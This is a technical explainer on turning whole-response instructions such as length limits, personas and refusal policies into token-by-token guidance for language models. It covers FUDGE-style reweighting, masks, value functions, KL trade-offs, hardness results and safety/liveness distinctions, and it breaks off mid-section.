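# Can whole-response instructions be turned into token-by-token guidance for language models?

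## What does it mean to guide a model token by token?

Token-level guidance steers a language model while it writes. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Guidance adjusts these probabilities so that the finished text is more likely to have a property that a user or developer wants. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) used it to make machine translations more formal, keep text on a topic and complete rhyming couplets. Guidance is harder when an instruction applies to the whole response. For example, the first sentence of an answer affects whether the answer will stay under 100 words, but nobody can tell from that sentence alone whether it will.

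### How a language model writes

A token is a word or part of a word. In English most tokens are close to whole words, but words in other languages split into smaller pieces. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. A 100-word limit is therefore different from a 100-token limit.

To produce the next token, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15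 and 0.08. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits, so adding 5 to all four logits would not change them.

The software then picks one token, a step called decoding. Always picking the most likely token (greedy decoding) tends to give dull, repetitive text, so most systems sample instead. They draw a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up 44% of the time. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random by dividing every logit by the same number. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "all" rises to 59%. Guidance also changes the logits, but it moves each one by its own amount, depending on how that token would affect the response.

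The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the result. This loop stops when the software draws a special token that marks the end of the response. If an answer is 60 words long, that is because the software happened to draw the end token after word 60.

A language model generating text can't go back and change a token it has already produced. Jurafsky and Martin describe greedy decoding as making the choice that is best locally, whether or not it looks best in hindsight, and a sampled token is just as final. The model's internal computations may well carry information about where a passage is heading, and modern models often write out a chain of reasoning first, where they can draft the answer, but they still produce the answer itself in order. When the model produces word 20, words 21 to 100 do not exist yet, and each will depend on word 20.

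### Instructions about the whole response

Three instructions will serve as examples. A length limit requires a response of fewer than 100 words. A persona requires the model to write as a particular character, say a ship's cook in 1850, throughout the response. A refusal policy requires the model to turn down certain requests, such as for help building a weapon, and to help with the rest. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) is the published system prompt for one of the company's models. (A system prompt is a standing instruction that the software places before the user's first message.) It includes similar instructions to keep responses "focused, brief, and concise", use a warm tone, and give no information that would help anyone make weapons.

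These are whole-response instructions because whether the model has followed them depends on the finished response. But the model works from a prefix, which is the prompt plus the response so far. After 80 words, a response is under the limit, but it may be the first third of an essay. The cook can be convincing for two paragraphs and then mention the refrigerator. A reply that opens with "I understand why you're asking" could go on to refuse or to explain everything.

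Anthropic faces the same problem at a larger scale. In its prompt for Opus 5, it tells the model to judge "the cumulative output of the conversation rather than each turn in isolation", because a series of harmless-looking steps can together produce a weapon design. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has a similar rule for the model to assess drawings of protected characters by "what the finished picture would add up to".

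Two quantities, reward and value, make the mismatch easier to handle. A reward is a number given to a finished response for how well it meets an instruction. For the length limit, it is 1 if the response has fewer than 100 words and 0 otherwise. An unfinished response has no reward yet, but it has a value, which is the average reward to expect when a particular model continues from that prefix. When the reward can only be 1 or 0, the value is the probability of success. The value depends on which model writes the rest. Starting from the same 80 words, a terse model may be much more likely than a chatty one to stop in time.

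### Adding a score to each candidate token

Most guidance methods share one recipe. It starts from a base model, which in this setting means the unmodified model whose probabilities the guidance will shift. (The base model may already have had plenty of training in following instructions.) Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, set the recipe out in its general form. For each candidate token, take the logarithm of its base probability and add a weighted score for the prefix with that token attached. Then put the sums through softmax, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. With λ for the weight, known as the guidance strength, this comes to:

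guided probability = base probability × exp(λ × score) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all the candidates. At λ = 0 the base model writes as usual, and increasing λ gives the score more weight.

Suppose a response must have fewer than 100 words, and the model has just finished a sentence at word 85. Suppose also that only three tokens can come next: "Another", which would start a new point; "So", which would start a closing remark; and the token that ends the response. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the finished response will have fewer than 100 words if the base model writes the rest.

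| Next token | Base probability | Chance of ending under 100 words | Guided probability, λ = 1 | Guided probability, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Another" | 50% | 10% | 11.6% | 1.6% |
| "So" | 30% | 60% | 41.9% | 34.5% |
| End of response | 20% | 100% | 46.5% | 63.9% |

For "So" at λ = 1, the log-probability is −1.20 and the score is −0.51, which add up to −1.71. Raising *e* to that power gives 0.18, the same as multiplying 0.30 by 0.60. The products for "Another" and the end token are 0.05 and 0.20. Dividing 0.18 by the sum of all three, 0.43, gives "So" a probability of 41.9%.

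That 0.43 is also the value of the prefix before any guidance, since it is the average of the three chances of success, weighted by how likely each token is. If the software guided only this token and the base model wrote the rest, the chance of staying under the limit would rise from 43% to 73% at λ = 1, and to 85% at λ = 2.

The result depends on whether the score is a logarithm. Yang and Klein multiply each token's probability by the predicted chance of success, which is the table's calculation at λ = 1. Other methods add the output of a reward model (a model trained to assign rewards) without taking its logarithm. At λ = 1, using the logarithm of the predicted chance multiplies the odds of ending the response rather than writing "Another" by 10, while using the raw chance would multiply them by about 2.5. A logarithm also rules out any token whose predicted chance is zero, while a raw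 score between 0 and 1 can only make that token less likely, not rule it out.

Scoring every token in the vocabulary at each step would be slow, so in practice the software scores only a shortlist. Yang and Klein keep the 200 tokens that the base model rates most likely. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) also uses a shortlist, which it scores with a value function.

### The price of steering

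A model could obey a length limit by ending every response at once, so we also need to measure how far guidance has pushed it away from its normal behaviour. The usual measure is KL divergence. For a single step, this is the average logarithm of each token's guided probability divided by its base probability, weighted by the guided probabilities. It is zero if guidance has changed nothing. In the example, it is 0.36 at λ = 1 and 0.74 at λ = 2. Raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the chance of success by 30 points, while raising it from 1 to 2 added 12 points for about the same increase in divergence.

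Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training assistants on people's preferences, makes the same trade-off. Chittepu and colleagues give its objective as the expected reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence. The KL penalty protects the quality of the language and makes the model less likely to earn high rewards that no longer reflect what people wanted.

Guidance can make text less grammatical, as Yang and Klein's poetry experiment suggests. They gave GPT2-Medium, a small model even then, the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The model had to supply a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. Without guidance, it never met all three requirements at once. With guidance, it did so 44% of the time, but an automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44. That tradeoff seems acceptable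 for a couplet but might not be for a medical answer.

### What the prefix is now and how it will end

The chances in the table are forecasts of how the response will end. A simpler program could just check whether the text so far has fewer than 100 words. All three candidates would pass and get the same score, so softmax would return the base probabilities unchanged. This check gives no guidance until the response reaches the limit, and by then the only remedy is to cut it off. A forecast can start to fall 50 words earlier, when the model opens a long list.

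Yang and Klein built their method on this distinction. Their predictor takes in a prefix and estimates whether the completed text will have the desired attribute. In one couplet, the second line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have been reasonable English, and a score for rhyme at that point would have favoured it. The guided model wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. In another test, the guided model was meant to use words from a list about space. It wrote of a "mysterious ship", and although "ship" was not on the list, the phrase led easily to "Earth", which was.

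Yang and Klein also ran PPLM, an earlier method that steers the very next token toward the attribute, and it completed no couplets correctly. This is not strong evidence for looking ahead, because they found that PPLM's predictors of rhyme and metre were very poor, which could explain the failure on its own. They suspect that the layer of the model those predictors use does not contain the information in an accessible form.

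### Forecasting the end, or waiting for it

The most direct way to predict how a response will end is to sample many completions of the same prefix, called rollouts. If the base model finishes the 85-word response 100 times after "So", and 60 of the results have fewer than 100 words, the estimated value is 0.60. Enough rollouts will make the estimate as accurate as needed, but running them for every candidate at every token would take far more computing than writing the response, so most methods train a model to predict the result instead. This model has a definite target, because *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that the right kind of value function would give exactly the correct next-token probabilities. Computing those probabilities directly means summing over every possible continuation, which Chittepu and colleagues describe as intractable.

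Best-of-K skips forecasting altogether by sampling K complete responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. It scores only finished text, so the mismatch between whole responses and single tokens does not arise. If 43% of a model's responses meet an instruction, four samples will include at least one success 89% of the time. Best-of-K works poorly when success is rare, as it is when an unguided GPT2-Medium writes couplets. At a success rate of 1%, for example, four samples include a success only 4% of the time, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 300 samples.

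Guidance has its clearest advantage in cases like that one, but other methods can do better elsewhere. Chittepu and colleagues tried to make a frozen model (one whose weights stay fixed) more helpful while keeping it harmless. Of the methods they tested that leave the model frozen, best-of-K balanced the two goals best, ahead of those that steer token by token.

### Steering a frozen model or training it

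Developers can also use scores on single tokens to train a model, changing its weights so that well-scored tokens become more likely without guidance during writing. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, covers both training and steering during writing. RLFH, a training method, breaks responses into factual statements, checks each one against outside sources, and turns the results into rewards for individual tokens, which it uses to train the model to make fewer false claims. RAD steers the model as it writes by combining each token's likelihood with a reward, to keep the text free of toxic language.

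Training takes a lot of computation up front, and Chittepu and colleagues point out that a developer may have to repeat it for each new application, group of users or change in safety requirements. Afterwards, the model runs at its normal speed. Steering adds work to every token, and Wu notes that methods which query the reward model separately for each candidate are slow. Some newer methods reduce this delay by scoring all the candidates in one pass. The advantage of steering is that the scorer stays separate from the model. Yang and Klein's predictor needs only the base model's logits, and it can be reused with a larger model that splits text into the same tokens. If a score turns out to be wrong, a developer can lower λ the same day, but a model trained on that score needs more training to undo its effect.

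## Can every whole-response instruction be split into token-level signals?

In principle, every whole-response instruction can be split into token-level signals if the base model has some chance of meeting it unaided. Each candidate token has an exact score, the probability that the finished response will meet the instruction if that token comes next. A model that weights its token choices by this score at every step always meets the instruction and otherwise writes as the base model would. However, the score does not determine how much each token contributed to a good response, and for some instructions no efficient program can compute it.

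### Bayes' rule for the next token

Call the instruction *a*. The base model gives the probability of each next token given the prefix. Guidance needs the probability of each next token given the prefix and given that the finished response will meet *a*. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(next token | prefix, *a*) = P(next token | prefix) × P(*a* | prefix plus token) ÷ P(*a* | prefix)

The first factor on the right is the base model's usual probability for the next token. The second is the value of the longer prefix, which here is the chance of success if the base model continues from that token. The divisor is the Z from the general recipe.

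Yang and Klein derived FUDGE from this formula, so they keep λ at 1. They note that a larger multiplier would be easy to add but would depart from Bayes' rule.

The formula assumes that the base model will write the rest of the response, although the guided model will, but this doesn't make the result wrong. The guided probability of a whole response is the product of the formula's values for all its tokens. In that product, the chance of success after each token except the last appears once as a multiplier and once, at the next step, as a divisor, so it cancels. This leaves the base probability of the response, times 1 if it meets the instruction or 0 if it doesn't, divided by the chance of success at the start. Responses that fail therefore have probability 0, and all the others become more likely by the same factor.

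In the 85-word example, guidance at λ = 1 raised the chance of success only to 73% because the guidance stopped after one token. If exact scores had guided every token, all responses would have stayed under the limit.

### Exactly one B

For example, suppose a toy model writes three tokens, each equally likely to be A or B, and the instruction is to write exactly one B. Three of the eight possible strings succeed (BAA, ABA and AAB), so the chance of success before it writes anything is 3/8.

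If the first token is A, the other two must include exactly one B. Two of the four possible endings do, so the chance is 1/2. If the first token is B, the other two must both be A, and the chance is 1/4. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for A and 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 for B. The guided model should therefore start with A two-thirds of the time.

After an opening A, the second token can be either letter. AA must be followed by B and AB by A, so each has a 1/2 chance of succeeding, and the guided model picks between them evenly. After an opening B, a second B would guarantee failure, so the model must write A. The third token has only one acceptable choice in every case. ABA and AAB each have probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and BAA has the remaining 1/3.

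Two simpler methods also satisfy the instruction every time. A mask bars only the tokens that make failure certain and keeps the other probabilities in proportion. Neither A nor B makes failure certain as the first token, so the mask leaves that choice unchanged and half of its strings are BAA. A greedy scorer picks whichever token makes the text so far contain exactly one B, so it writes B first and only A after that.

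| Method | BAA | ABA | AAB | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact guidance | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.98 |
| Mask | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.04 |
| Greedy scorer of present satisfaction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.08 |

The three methods would score equally on a test that measured only success, but they distort the base model by different amounts. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove that, of all distributions that always meet the instruction, the exact one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. They also point out that it preserves the base model's relative probabilities for responses that meet the instruction. If the base model is 100 times more likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than in Africa, and both sentences meet the instruction, exact guidance keeps that ratio at 100.

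### What a mask misses

Masks are popular because they take little computation. To make a model produce valid code or JSON (a common format for structured data), software often uses a mask to bar every token that would break the format's rules. But as *GrammarRL* (2026) notes, a mask depends only on whether a valid ending is still possible, not on how likely the model is to write one.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with an instruction never to use the word "malaria". Exact guidance would make the model less likely to begin a sentence with "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of". A mask does nothing until "malaria" is the next word, and then forces the model to finish the sentence some other way. A similar problem arises when a word such as "good" is required. Software could withhold the end token until the model has written the word, but that would do little to make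 the model write it early. Kim and colleagues confirmed in a simple experiment that this shortcut approximates the exact distribution poorly.

Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that a mask is exact only if all the allowed tokens have the same chance of leading to a valid ending. They measured the distortion from masking on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The distance between masking and exact guidance was 0.17 to 0.68 for JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, and reached 0.996 for strings of 16 balanced brackets. The bracket test is an extreme case, because the unguided model had about a one in ten million chance of writing a valid string.

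A rough estimate of the missing probability can remove much of the distortion. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, sampled 1,000 unguided outputs for each format and trained a small model to predict, at each token, whether the finished output would be valid. They then multiplied each allowed token's probability by the prediction. This cut the KL divergence from the exact distribution by a factor of four to five on average and took at most 25% longer than masking alone.

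### How value moves as the response grows

In the toy model, the value starts at 3/8, then rises to 1/2 if the first token is A or falls to 1/4 if it is B. The base model writes each letter half the time, so the average value after one token is still 3/8. For any base model and any reward, the value of any prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

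In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a prefix scorer to estimate value and express this property in terms of advantage. A model's advantage is the expected change in value when it picks the next token. The base model's advantage is always zero, and guidance has to make the advantage positive. With exact guidance in the toy model, the average value rises from 0.375 to 0.417 after one token, 0.5 after two and 1 at the end.

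The martingale property also gives an easy test of a prefix scorer. Over many responses from the base model, a correct scorer's average score is the same at every position. A scorer that checks for exactly one B so far fails, since its average is 0 at the start, 1/2 after one token, 1/2 after two and 3/8 at the end. However, a scorer can pass this test and still be useless for guidance, for example if it gives every unfinished prefix 3/8.

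Once a response is complete there is nothing left to predict, so its value equals its reward. This gives a simple way to divide the reward among the tokens:

final reward = starting value + the sum of the changes in value at each token

For AAB, the value rises from 3/8 to 1/2, stays there, and then rises to 1. The three tokens get credits of +1/8, 0 and +1/2, which bring the starting value of 3/8 up to the reward of 1. For a failed response such as AAA, the credits are +1/8, 0 and −1/2, which bring the starting value down to 0.

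These credits don't always match intuition. In ABA, the B is the letter the instruction required, but it gets no credit because another A would also have left the chance of success at 1/2. The last A gets +1/2 only because it isn't a B.

### Why token credit is not unique

The changes in value add up to the right total because the intermediate values cancel. But that would happen with any prefix score, as long as it equals the reward on finished responses. Here are three ways to divide the reward for BAA:

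| Prefix score | Starting score | Credit for B | Credit for first A | Credit for last A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 3/8 | −1/8 | +1/4 | +1/2 | 1 |
| 1 if the text so far has exactly one B, otherwise 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 until the response is finished, then the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

The check for exactly one B so far gives all the credit to the opening B, even though that B lowers the chance of success. Both this check and a score that stays at 0 until the end account for the reward perfectly. But a model that follows the check greedily only ever writes BAA, and the other score gives no guidance on the first two tokens.

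*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) uses another split, based on a proof that any reward for a whole response equals a sum of token log-probabilities plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The split assigns every complete response a probability proportional to exp(reward), then derives the probability of each token given the tokens before it. For BAA, the token credits are −0.83, −0.43 and −0.31, with a constant of 2.58. Log-probabilities can't be positive, so a negative credit here doesn't mean that the token made the response worse.

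Another approach starts from the correct guided model and works backwards. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) relates the final reward to the logarithm of the ratio of each token's guided probability to its base probability. In the toy model, these logarithms are −0.41, 0.69 and 0.69 for BAA, and 0.29, 0 and 0.69 for AAB. Both sets add up to 0.98, the logarithm of 8/3, because exact guidance makes every valid string 8/3 times as likely as before.

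Token credits adding up to the right reward is no evidence that they will steer the model well. Steering depends on how the score ranks the possible tokens at a single position and how far apart their scores are.

### Graded rewards

Bayes' rule covers instructions that a response either meets or breaks. Many rewards are matters of degree, such as a score from 0 to 1 for how helpful an answer is. The usual aim is then the one from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to choose the distribution over whole responses that maximises:

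λ × expected reward − KL divergence from the base model

The best distribution, which we call the target, multiplies the base probability of each complete response by exp(λ × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. It is best because the objective for any distribution equals a constant minus that distribution's KL divergence from the target. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only for the target itself.

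*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) shows how to turn this into a rule for single tokens. Fix a prefix and a candidate token, and add up the target probabilities of all the complete responses that begin that way. The base probability of the token comes out as a common factor, which leaves:

guided probability ∝ base probability × expected value of exp(λ × reward)

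The expectation is over the ways the base model might finish the response. Mudgal and colleagues' rule for single tokens looks almost the same, but it multiplies the base probability by exp(λ × expected reward), so it averages the reward before taking the exponential rather than after.

The order of averaging and exponentiating matters. Suppose that λ is 4 and the base model is equally likely to write either of two tokens. The first leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the second always leads to 0.5. Both have an expected reward of 0.5, so Mudgal and colleagues' rule multiplies each by exp(2), about 7.4, and they remain equally likely. The whole-response rule multiplies the first by the average of exp(4) and exp(0), about 27.8, and the second by 7.4, so the first becomes about 3.8 times as likely as the second.

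This preference is sensible because guidance will also apply to the later tokens that decide whether the reward is 1 or 0. The outcome is a matter of luck only if the base model writes those tokens without guidance. At λ = 4, the guided model would get a reward of 1 about 98% of the time after taking the gamble. After subtracting the KL penalty for doing so, the gamble is worth 0.83, compared with 0.5 for the certain token. If a coin toss set the reward after the response was finished, guidance could not affect the result, and averaging first would be correct.

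Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their rule exactly solves a narrower problem. It weighs the expected gain from the next token against the KL divergence at that token, assuming the base model will write everything afterwards. At low guidance strength, their rule and the whole-response rule nearly agree. At λ = 0.5, the whole-response rule favours the gamble by only 1.03 to 1.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, give an example in which guidance by expected reward misses most of the available reward. A safe branch always leads to a reward of 0.1. On a risky branch, the base model gets a reward of 1 in 5% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.05. As λ grows, guidance by expected reward increasingly chooses the safe branch, and its average reward approaches 0.1. The whole-response rule starts to favour the risky branch at a λ of about 1.4, and its average reward approaches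 1 as λ grows further.

The difference also affects instructions that a response either meets or breaks. In the toy model, with a reward of 1 for exactly one B, the whole-response rule favours A as the first token by a ratio that approaches 2 to 1 as λ grows, which matches Bayes' rule. Guidance by expected reward favours A by exp(λ/4), which grows without limit. The ratio is 2.7 to 1 at λ = 4 and 12 to 1 at λ = 10. At large enough λ, the model would almost never write BAA, although BAA meets the instruction as well as ABA and AAB do.

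Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they guided models on math problems. As they raised the strength of guidance by expected reward, KL divergence grew very quickly and accuracy eventually fell below the unguided model's. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 43.9% without guidance, 45.3% with guidance by expected reward (KL divergence 26.8) and 46.7% with their method (KL divergence 8.7).

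The gain in accuracy may not come from the formula alone, because the method also trains its scorer differently. One difference, a second round of training on text from the guided model, raised accuracy by about a point in the paper's own tests. The gap in KL divergence is much larger, and the theory predicts it.

### When nobody can compute the score

In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) establish an exact one-to-one correspondence between models that score whole sequences and models that assign next-token probabilities. But the correspondence is between mathematical functions, which may be impractical to compute.

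*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) shows this with texts that consist of a Boolean formula followed by an assignment of true or false to its variables. A finished text is valid if the assignment makes the formula true, which is easy to check by filling in the values. One of the paper's formulas is "(A1 or not A2 or A3) and (A1 or not A4)". The assignment 1101 makes A1, A2 and A4 true and A3 false, so the formula is true because A1 alone satisfies both brackets.

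A prefix that stops right after the formula can still succeed only if some assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether one exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. With 50 variables, there are about a quadrillion assignments. An exact value function would solve the problem immediately, because the prefix's value is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution.

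Lin and colleagues turn this into a theorem about next-token models. From any formula, they construct a related one that always has a solution, but has one starting with 1 only if the original formula also has a solution. If a model had the right probabilities, those for the first token after the new formula would therefore show whether the original has a solution. They conclude that no model can get these probabilities right for texts of every length unless its size or running time grows faster than any polynomial in the length. More training data would not help, and even getting within a constant factor of the right probabilities is too hard. The proof assumes that NP-complete problems stay hard even with a limited set of precomputed hints for each input length, which can include trained weights.

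Kim and colleagues extend the result to steering. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, then there is an efficient base model and an efficient check on finished responses for which no efficient next-token model exactly reproduces the distribution of the base model's responses that pass the check. A base model with an efficient prefix scorer attached is itself an efficient next-token model, so under the same assumption, some instructions have no scorer that is both fast and exact.

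Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that even for an instruction as simple as ending at an exact length, it can be intractable to compute the probability that a response complies. Their example is a model that writes a random assignment of true and false values to a formula's variables, stops if the assignment satisfies the formula, and otherwise writes one more symbol before stopping. The probability that it stops at the shorter length is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, and counting those is at least as hard as finding one. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about the probability that a text ends in the word "love". The difficulty here comes from the model, whose next token can depend in complicated ways on everything before it. Standard methods can compute such probabilities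 exactly for a simple model that looks back only a fixed number of words.

Later work has considered models that don't have to write everything in reading order. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of texts that state a large number and then its prime factors. A program can easily produce such texts by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. An efficient left-to-right model has to state the number first and then factor it, which cryptographers assume is infeasible for large numbers.

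A hidden draft can avoid this problem, since the model can choose the primes there before it writes the text. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden text adds considerable power when it comes before the visible text, and *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites findings that written-out reasoning steps extend what these models can compute. But if a user supplies the formula or the number, the model has to solve the problem in the draft, and under the same assumptions as before, it can't do that in every case with a draft of reasonable length. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) gives a left-to-right model a limited form of planning. On several tasks, this model outperformed ordinary models with more parameters.

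These hardness results concern exact answers or the worst case, and Pachet and Roy stress that models often satisfy constraints on length, rhyme and metre approximately. For many instructions, an estimate is enough. A thousand rollouts will usually estimate the chance of staying under 100 words to within about three percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a token that leads to a 10% chance from one that leads to 60%. Rollouts don't help with a formula that has 50 variables and a single solution, because random assignments would almost never hit it.

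Nie and colleagues give a bound that shows how accurate the estimates need to be. If every estimated chance of success is within δ of the true value, the guided distribution for the next token is within δ ÷ (average chance − δ) of the exact one in total variation distance, where the average is the mean chance of success over the allowed tokens. If the average chance is 50% and the estimates are within 5 points, the distance is at most about 0.11. If the average chance is 6%, the same accuracy gives a bound of 5, which guarantees nothing because the distance can't exceed 1. Estimates therefore need to be most accurate for instructions that the base model rarely satisfies, which are also the ones for which best-of-K needs the most samples.

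## Which instructions can be checked before the response is finished?

A score for an unfinished response has to be an estimate only while later text could still change whether the response follows the instruction. If a response must not contain the word "guarantee", it fails at the first "guarantee", whatever comes after. Instructions differ in how early the outcome can become certain, and in whether that early outcome can be success, failure or either.

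### What a prefix can settle

A response can break some instructions, such as a word ban or a maximum length, before it is finished, and no later text can undo the violation. Checking a word ban sometimes requires seeing the next token. If the banned word is "can", a response that has just reached the token "can" may not have broken the rule, because the next token could turn the word into "candle".

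A response can permanently meet some instructions before it is finished. For example, a customer-service reply told to mention the refund policy has done so as soon as the policy appears, whatever comes later. But a checker can't confirm that the reply states the policy correctly until the end, because it could give the right rule in its first sentence and contradict it in its fifth.

Some instructions can't be confirmed as met until the response ends. If a response must have exactly 100 words, a checker can detect failure at word 101 but can't confirm success until the response stops. Whether a poem ends on a rhyme depends on its last word. Balanced overall tone is the hardest of these to check early, because three paragraphs of praise may be the first half of a balanced review, and one harsh closing line can spoil a review that was balanced until then.

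Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call a prefix definitive if every possible continuation leads to the same verdict. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, use four labels, which also record how things would stand if the text stopped now. They developed their method for monitoring business processes, but the labels work equally well for a reply that must have fewer than 100 words, mention the refund policy and end with a question:

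| Latest text | Under 100 words | Mentions refunds | Ends with a question | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for writing." | Met for now | Unmet for now | Unmet for now | Unmet for now |
| "You can return any order within 30 days for a refund." | Met for now | Met for good | Unmet for now | Unmet for now |
| "Would you like a return label?" | Met for now | Met for good | Met for now | Met for now |
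| The 100th word | Broken for good | Met for good | Unmet for now | Broken for good |

The last column doesn't always follow from the others. Suppose a reply must include the exact phrase "refund policy" and stay within a length limit, and after 98 words it lacks the phrase and has room for only one more word. Each instruction could still be met on its own, but the reply can no longer meet both. Amjad and colleagues give the reverse case, a combination that is certain to be met. "At some point *a* is true, or at some point *a* is false" is certain before anything has happened, although neither half is certain alone. Software therefore has to track combined instructions together.

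### When avoiding bad words is enough

In a footnote, Yang and Klein define an attribute as prefix-checkable at the word level if a system can guarantee success by never choosing a word that immediately violates it. Their example of such a system is Hafez, an earlier poetry generator that enforces metre and rhyme as hard rules at every step. They note that this approach could achieve a 100% success rate on their couplets, compared with FUDGE's 44%. They designed FUDGE not to rely on this property because many attributes, including topic and formality, lack it.

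Rhyme can be checked from the partial text here, even though it depends on the last word. The line has ten syllables, so the software can tell when the final word is due and block every word that doesn't rhyme. This works as long as the software can recognise each wrong choice when it comes up and an acceptable alternative remains. Balanced tone is harder to check this way because usually no single word makes a review unbalanced.

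The refund reply shows how the second condition can fail. Its first 98 words violate no instruction, but no continuation can make the reply valid. To prevent this, the software has to block every token that leads to a dead end, meaning a prefix with no valid completion.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists drew a similar distinction decades ago for programs that may run forever. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, such as two processes using the same resource at once. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, such as every request getting an answer. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the second idea precise and set the two definitions side by side:

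- If an infinite run violates a safety property, some finite part of the run has already made the violation irremediable.
- For a liveness property, every finite part of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property.

They also proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part requires the run never to reach a point from which success is impossible. The liveness part excludes exactly the runs that could have succeeded at every point but never did.

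If responses have no maximum length, the instruction "finish a reply that mentions the refund policy" has a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part is never to stop before the mention, which software can enforce by withholding the end token until then. The liveness part is to stop eventually, which software can't ensure by barring tokens one at a time if the model can always keep writing. *Runtime Consultants* (2025) describes the same limit in enforcement monitors and shields, two standard tools for enforcing rules on running programs that are fundamentally restricted to safety properties.

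A maximum length turns every instruction into a safety property. If every response must stop by token 500, every failure is definite by then. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) similarly points out that "eventually" is rarely useful, and that a requirement to deliver a result within two seconds is a safety property, because a program has violated it once two seconds pass without a result. Alpern and Schneider observe that only the property that every run satisfies is both a safety property and a liveness property, so with a cap, no instruction that a response could fail is a liveness property. The useful question is then how early a prefix can settle the outcome.

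The distinction also applies to graded rewards. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) defines a score as safe if every run that falls short of a threshold has a finite beginning that already rules that threshold out. Suppose a response starts with a score of 1 and loses 0.1 for each exclamation mark. After three exclamation marks, it can't score more than 0.7. A tone score that later sentences can raise or lower has no such bound until the response has little room left.

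### An open outcome can still be predictable

A prefix can make the outcome nearly certain without settling it. The correctness of a maths answer is an example, since a solution can go wrong or recover until its last line. In an appendix, *PS-PPO* (2026) tests how often this happens on the 500 problems of MATH-500 by generating one solution to each problem, cutting it off halfway, and sampling 32 new endings. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for 73% of the problems, at least 80% of the endings were correct. Among solutions that turned out correct, 83% had reached this 80% level by halfway and 93% by three-quarters of the way.

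Some of that predictability comes from the problem rather than the partial solution. The same model gets about 82% of MATH-500 right, so many easy problems would probably pass the 80% mark before the model wrote anything. Length is also partly predictable from the prompt. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained a simple predictor on Llama-3.1-8B's internal state at the end of each prompt in a set of school maths problems. The predictor's estimates of final length were off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median.

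Predictions can also change abruptly. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) took responses from GPT-3.5 and sampled new endings from each token, including some that began with a likely alternative token. For one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome for the first 33 tokens. At token 34, the outcomes shifted sharply to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. The paper found such abrupt changes, or forks, in many responses, some at punctuation marks. A check for definite errors might find nothing wrong at a fork like the one at token 34, even though the chance of success has just fallen sharply.

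### How much of the outcome is decided

A natural measure of predictability is the share of the final outcome's variance that the value explains after *t* tokens:

share decided after *t* tokens = variance of the value after *t* tokens ÷ variance of the final reward

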